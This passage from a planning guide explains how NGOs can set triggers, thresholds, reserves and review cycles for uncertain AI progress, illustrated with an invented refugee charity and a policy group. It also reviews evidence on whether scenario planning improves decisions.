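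The one-off costs belong in the same total because fast AI progress could cause both the job losses and the fraud. If donations fell by half, the charity would need £820,000. It now holds £400,000, so it could save £75,000 in each of the first two years to reach £550,000. It could also agree now which projects it would cut if the fall were larger.

#### When to review the plan

The charity commits to its 2027 budget, treats 2028 as provisional and only outlines 2029. Two or three staff check the triggers each quarter. Every October, before setting the next budget, managers score the whole strategy again. Any contract that runs beyond 2028 needs a clause that lets the charity end it early.

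### Triggers: what would change the plan

A trigger needs an indicator, a source, a threshold and a response, all agreed before the event. The charity's list might look like this.

| Kind | Indicator | Source | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Cloned voice passes for a caseworker's in clients' main language | Own test each quarter with ten listeners | Four listeners fooled | Give every family a code word to ask callers for |
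| Capability | Downloadable model breaks into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network | Institute's reports | First success | Move case files to separate storage within 60 days |
| Access | Supplier or government limits use of an AI tool abroad | Supplier's notices, checked weekly | Any limit in a country where staff work | Switch supplier within two days |
| Adoption | Adverts for junior office jobs in clients' cities | Monthly count on two job sites | 25% below the previous year for two quarters | Open the advice service |
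| Harm | Families who lost a payment to a scam in the past three months | Survey of 200 families chosen at random each quarter | Seven families | Change payment details only in person for three months |
| Harm | Regular donors cancelling | Monthly bank records | 1.5 times the same month last year, two months running | Freeze hiring and call a board meeting within 14 days |
| Forecast | Date by which AI can do all office work | Two forecasting groups, checked every six months | Both medians move at least a year in the same direction | Score the strategy again |

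Capability indicators usually move first, but they don't show whether anyone will be harmed. This spring AI found thousands of serious software flaws, but for months attackers exploited few of them. A charity that had shut its online services in May would have seriously disrupted its work over a false alarm. Harm indicators show actual damage, but they come late. The NCSC did not report this autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks until late November, so a charity waiting for that statement would have acted about two months late.

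The charity therefore responds to a capability indicator with a cheap, reversible measure, such as code words, and waits for evidence of harm or adoption before spending heavily. It responds to forecasts only by reviewing the plan, because forecasters have moved their dates by a year or more within a single quarter.

#### Why the charity should run its own survey

Official fraud figures arrive too late for a quarterly review and contain little information about refugees, so the charity needs its own count. Complaints are a poor substitute because their number also depends on how many victims report the fraud. Suppose scammers take payments from 2% of the 9,000 families each quarter, or 180 families. If one victim in ten told the charity, it would hear of 18 cases. If a poster campaign raised that to one in five, complaints would double even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

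A random survey avoids this problem, but families who have just lost money to a scam caller may not answer the phone. Caseworkers should therefore ask some of the questions in person.

#### False alarms and missed alarms

UNDP suggests that teams ask at what point they would feel uncomfortable continuing unchanged. This is a good start, but a survey also needs a numerical threshold, and any threshold will sometimes mislead. If 2% of families lose a payment in a normal quarter, a sample of 200 families will include four who lost one on average, and sometimes seven or more by chance. The table compares two thresholds.

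| Threshold | False alarm in a normal quarter | False alarms expected in three years | Chance of noticing a doubling of fraud within one quarter | Within two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 families | 11% | 1.3 | 69% | 90% |
| 9 families | 2% | 0.2 | 41% | 65% |

The better threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose three months of in-person changes cost £5,000 in staff time and would stop the extra fraud. If fraud doubled, another 180 families would each lose £150, a total of £27,000 a quarter. The lower threshold is then cheaper if the chance that fraud has doubled is above about 7% in any quarter. The board should expect about one false alarm during the plan and agree beforehand that it won't count as a failure. Otherwise staff may ignore the next alarm.

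An organisation can also miss a warning because nobody thought to watch for the event. The International Civil Society Centre's *Strategic Decision-Making in a Whirly World*, written in 2021, draws on interviews with strategy staff at 14 international organisations and movements. Only one, the sight-loss charity Sightsavers, seems to have considered a pandemic in advance, after a 2019 review of possible disruptions. That review also flagged antibiotic resistance, which has not yet caused a comparable crisis. A useful watch list will include many dangers that don't occur during the plan, so monitoring each one has to take little effort.

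### How the plan differs for an NGO that works on AI

An aid charity can save its most expensive responses until harm appears. A group that exists to prevent that harm has to act earlier, using capability test results, company announcements and the dates of parliamentary votes as triggers.

Suppose a policy group with 12 staff is planning a three-year study of who should pay when AI causes damage. It could decide now that if a leading company reports that AI does most of its research, two of the group's researchers will switch within a month to drafting a bill. The group might also need a reserve so it can hire quickly during the few months when politicians are paying attention, whereas the aid charity saves to survive a fall in income.

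Public false alarms do such a group more harm than private ones, because a campaign that declares an emergency too early loses credibility. Reassigning two researchers is private and easy to reverse. The group could therefore set a low threshold for changing its own work and a much higher one for issuing public warnings.

Michael Dickens's report on neglected projects in AI safety, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is one example of planning around an early date. Rethink Priorities' summary cites forecasts of a 25% to 75% chance of transformative AI within five to ten years, and says that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. Dickens chose to focus on persuading policymakers rather than on research. He writes that a field would ideally spend 10 to 20 years building a consensus on AI policy before campaigning for it,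 but that by then it would probably be too late. Two of his four top projects are talking to policymakers about extinction risk and writing legislation. The other two concern the welfare of animals in a world with transformative AI.

A range of 25% to 75% is too wide to guide a budget much by itself. If work on early arrival does twice as much good per pound, the logarithmic formula would give it 40% of the budget at a probability of 25% and 86% at 75%. Dickens's second argument depends less on dates. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, so another advocate may add more than another researcher even if AI arrives late. This argument weakens as other organisations follow his advice.

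The report is one person's judgement after three months' work, and Dickens says he has no background in policy. He also assumes that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. A funder that doubts this would need to redo the comparison, but could still state its own assumptions as openly as he does.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Researchers have shown that scenario exercises change people's minds. They have much less evidence that the exercises lead to better decisions, and almost none that organisations achieve more as a result.

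The most relevant experiments involved experts making real decisions. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on workshops for American transport planners who were choosing roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert judged the investments a few days before the workshop, spent a morning working through one scenario, then heard how the investments had fared in the others. In one workshop 55% of judgements changed in direction or confidence, and in another 70% did. Average confidence hardly changed, but experts came to prefer more flexible options.

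The planners needed everyone's advice, so there was no control group. Some people would have changed their answers anyway when asked a second time, and nobody will know for decades which answers were right. The preference for flexibility is encouraging for an NGO that faces disputed forecasts, though flexibility costs money and isn't always worth it.

Phadnis and colleagues also found that after studying a single scenario, experts favoured an investment more if it did well in that scenario and less if it did badly. This is a reason to be careful with the half-hour shortcut in *Anticipating Futures*, in which a busy organisation tests its strategy in only one scenario. Staff who used only the Rapid automation scenario might become too willing to close every training course.

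Controlled experiments have mostly used students. In one with 252 management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning improved decision quality, as rated by the students themselves, more than traditional planning tools did. It also made their choices depend less on how the researchers worded the problem. *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design* (2023) compared groups of product designers with and without scenarios and found small improvements in six of seven good decision practices.

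Evidence about whole organisations is weaker still. Phadnis and colleagues cite a study in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but successful firms may have more time and money for it. Individual cases are also weak evidence. The delivery company UPS bought a chain of shops in 2001 partly because of a scenario about a deregulated global market, but MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* treats this as an anecdote, not proof. Marina Gorbis, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a 2010 simulation of a respiratory pandemic run by the institute she heads. Many participants later got in touch to say they had felt ready for COVID-19, but those who felt unprepared had less reason to do so.

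A review by the European Environment Agency found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that supporters often claim for scenario planning, though the limited research did suggest some gains. Scenarios had less effect when they identified a threat to which the organisation had no workable response. An NGO should therefore spend more of its time planning responses than writing scenarios.

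This evidence justifies a few days of work, but probably not months. The development charity WaterAid built its own scenarios during the pandemic. According to the International Civil Society Centre, the work was longer and more laborious than expected, although it produced a useful resource for WaterAid's country teams. Most NGOs would do better to adapt published scenarios.

### Restricted grants, small staffs and boards that want one date

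When a trigger fires, the invented charity can't redirect the 60% of its income that comes from restricted grants, because funders have already decided what that money is for. It can ask each funder to agree in advance to a specific change, for example that the training grant will pay for apprenticeships instead if office job adverts fall by a quarter. Funders may accept this more readily than a general request for flexibility because they know exactly what they are approving. If half of the restricted money came with a clause that let the charity move 15% of it, the charity could redirect another £270,000 a year. If a funder refuses, the charity can ask for a shorter grant or avoid hiring permanent staff for that project.

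A charity with only five employees can skip the diary entries and workshops. It could list five assumptions, spend an afternoon testing them against three possible futures in a spreadsheet, and choose three triggers from figures it already collects, such as cancelled donations. Half an hour each quarter is enough to check the triggers. Several small charities could also share one person who follows AI news and tests voice-cloning tools, since they all need the same information.

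A board may want a single forecast, and a budget does need one set of figures. The director can tell the board, "We are budgeting for steady AI progress and a 2% rise in donations. If cancellations reach this level, we will freeze hiring." The board then gets its central forecast and also approves what happens if that forecast is wrong. Approving the response beforehand saves time, and each month saved is worth £45,000 in the reserve calculation.

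Some boards will take part in scenario planning and change nothing. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and concludes that interviewing people beforehand can help show whether an organisation is ready to act. Warning signs include defending a failing strategy and putting off hard choices or passing them to someone else. A director could privately ask each trustee what evidence would persuade them to close a programme. If none of them can name any, workshops are unlikely to help.

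A charity that changed its plan with every piece of AI news would struggle to finish a training course. UNDP advises teams not to keep rewriting programmes or chase every new trend. It recommends compiling signs of change every three months and discussing them at least every six months. The charity can add a rule that the plan stays the same between reviews unless a trigger is met, and that anyone already on a course can finish it.

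NGOs balance stability and change in different ways. In 2021, the International Civil Society Centre reported that Greenpeace kept a ten-year framework but left its implementation flexible, while Amnesty International checked for new developments every six weeks in its project on China's influence abroad. Sightsavers stopped giving its programme strategies fixed end dates and now reviews them when circumstances or progress require it. That suits an organisation that watches its surroundings closely, but others may never review a strategy that has no end date, so most NGOs should keep a fixed date as well as their triggers for review.
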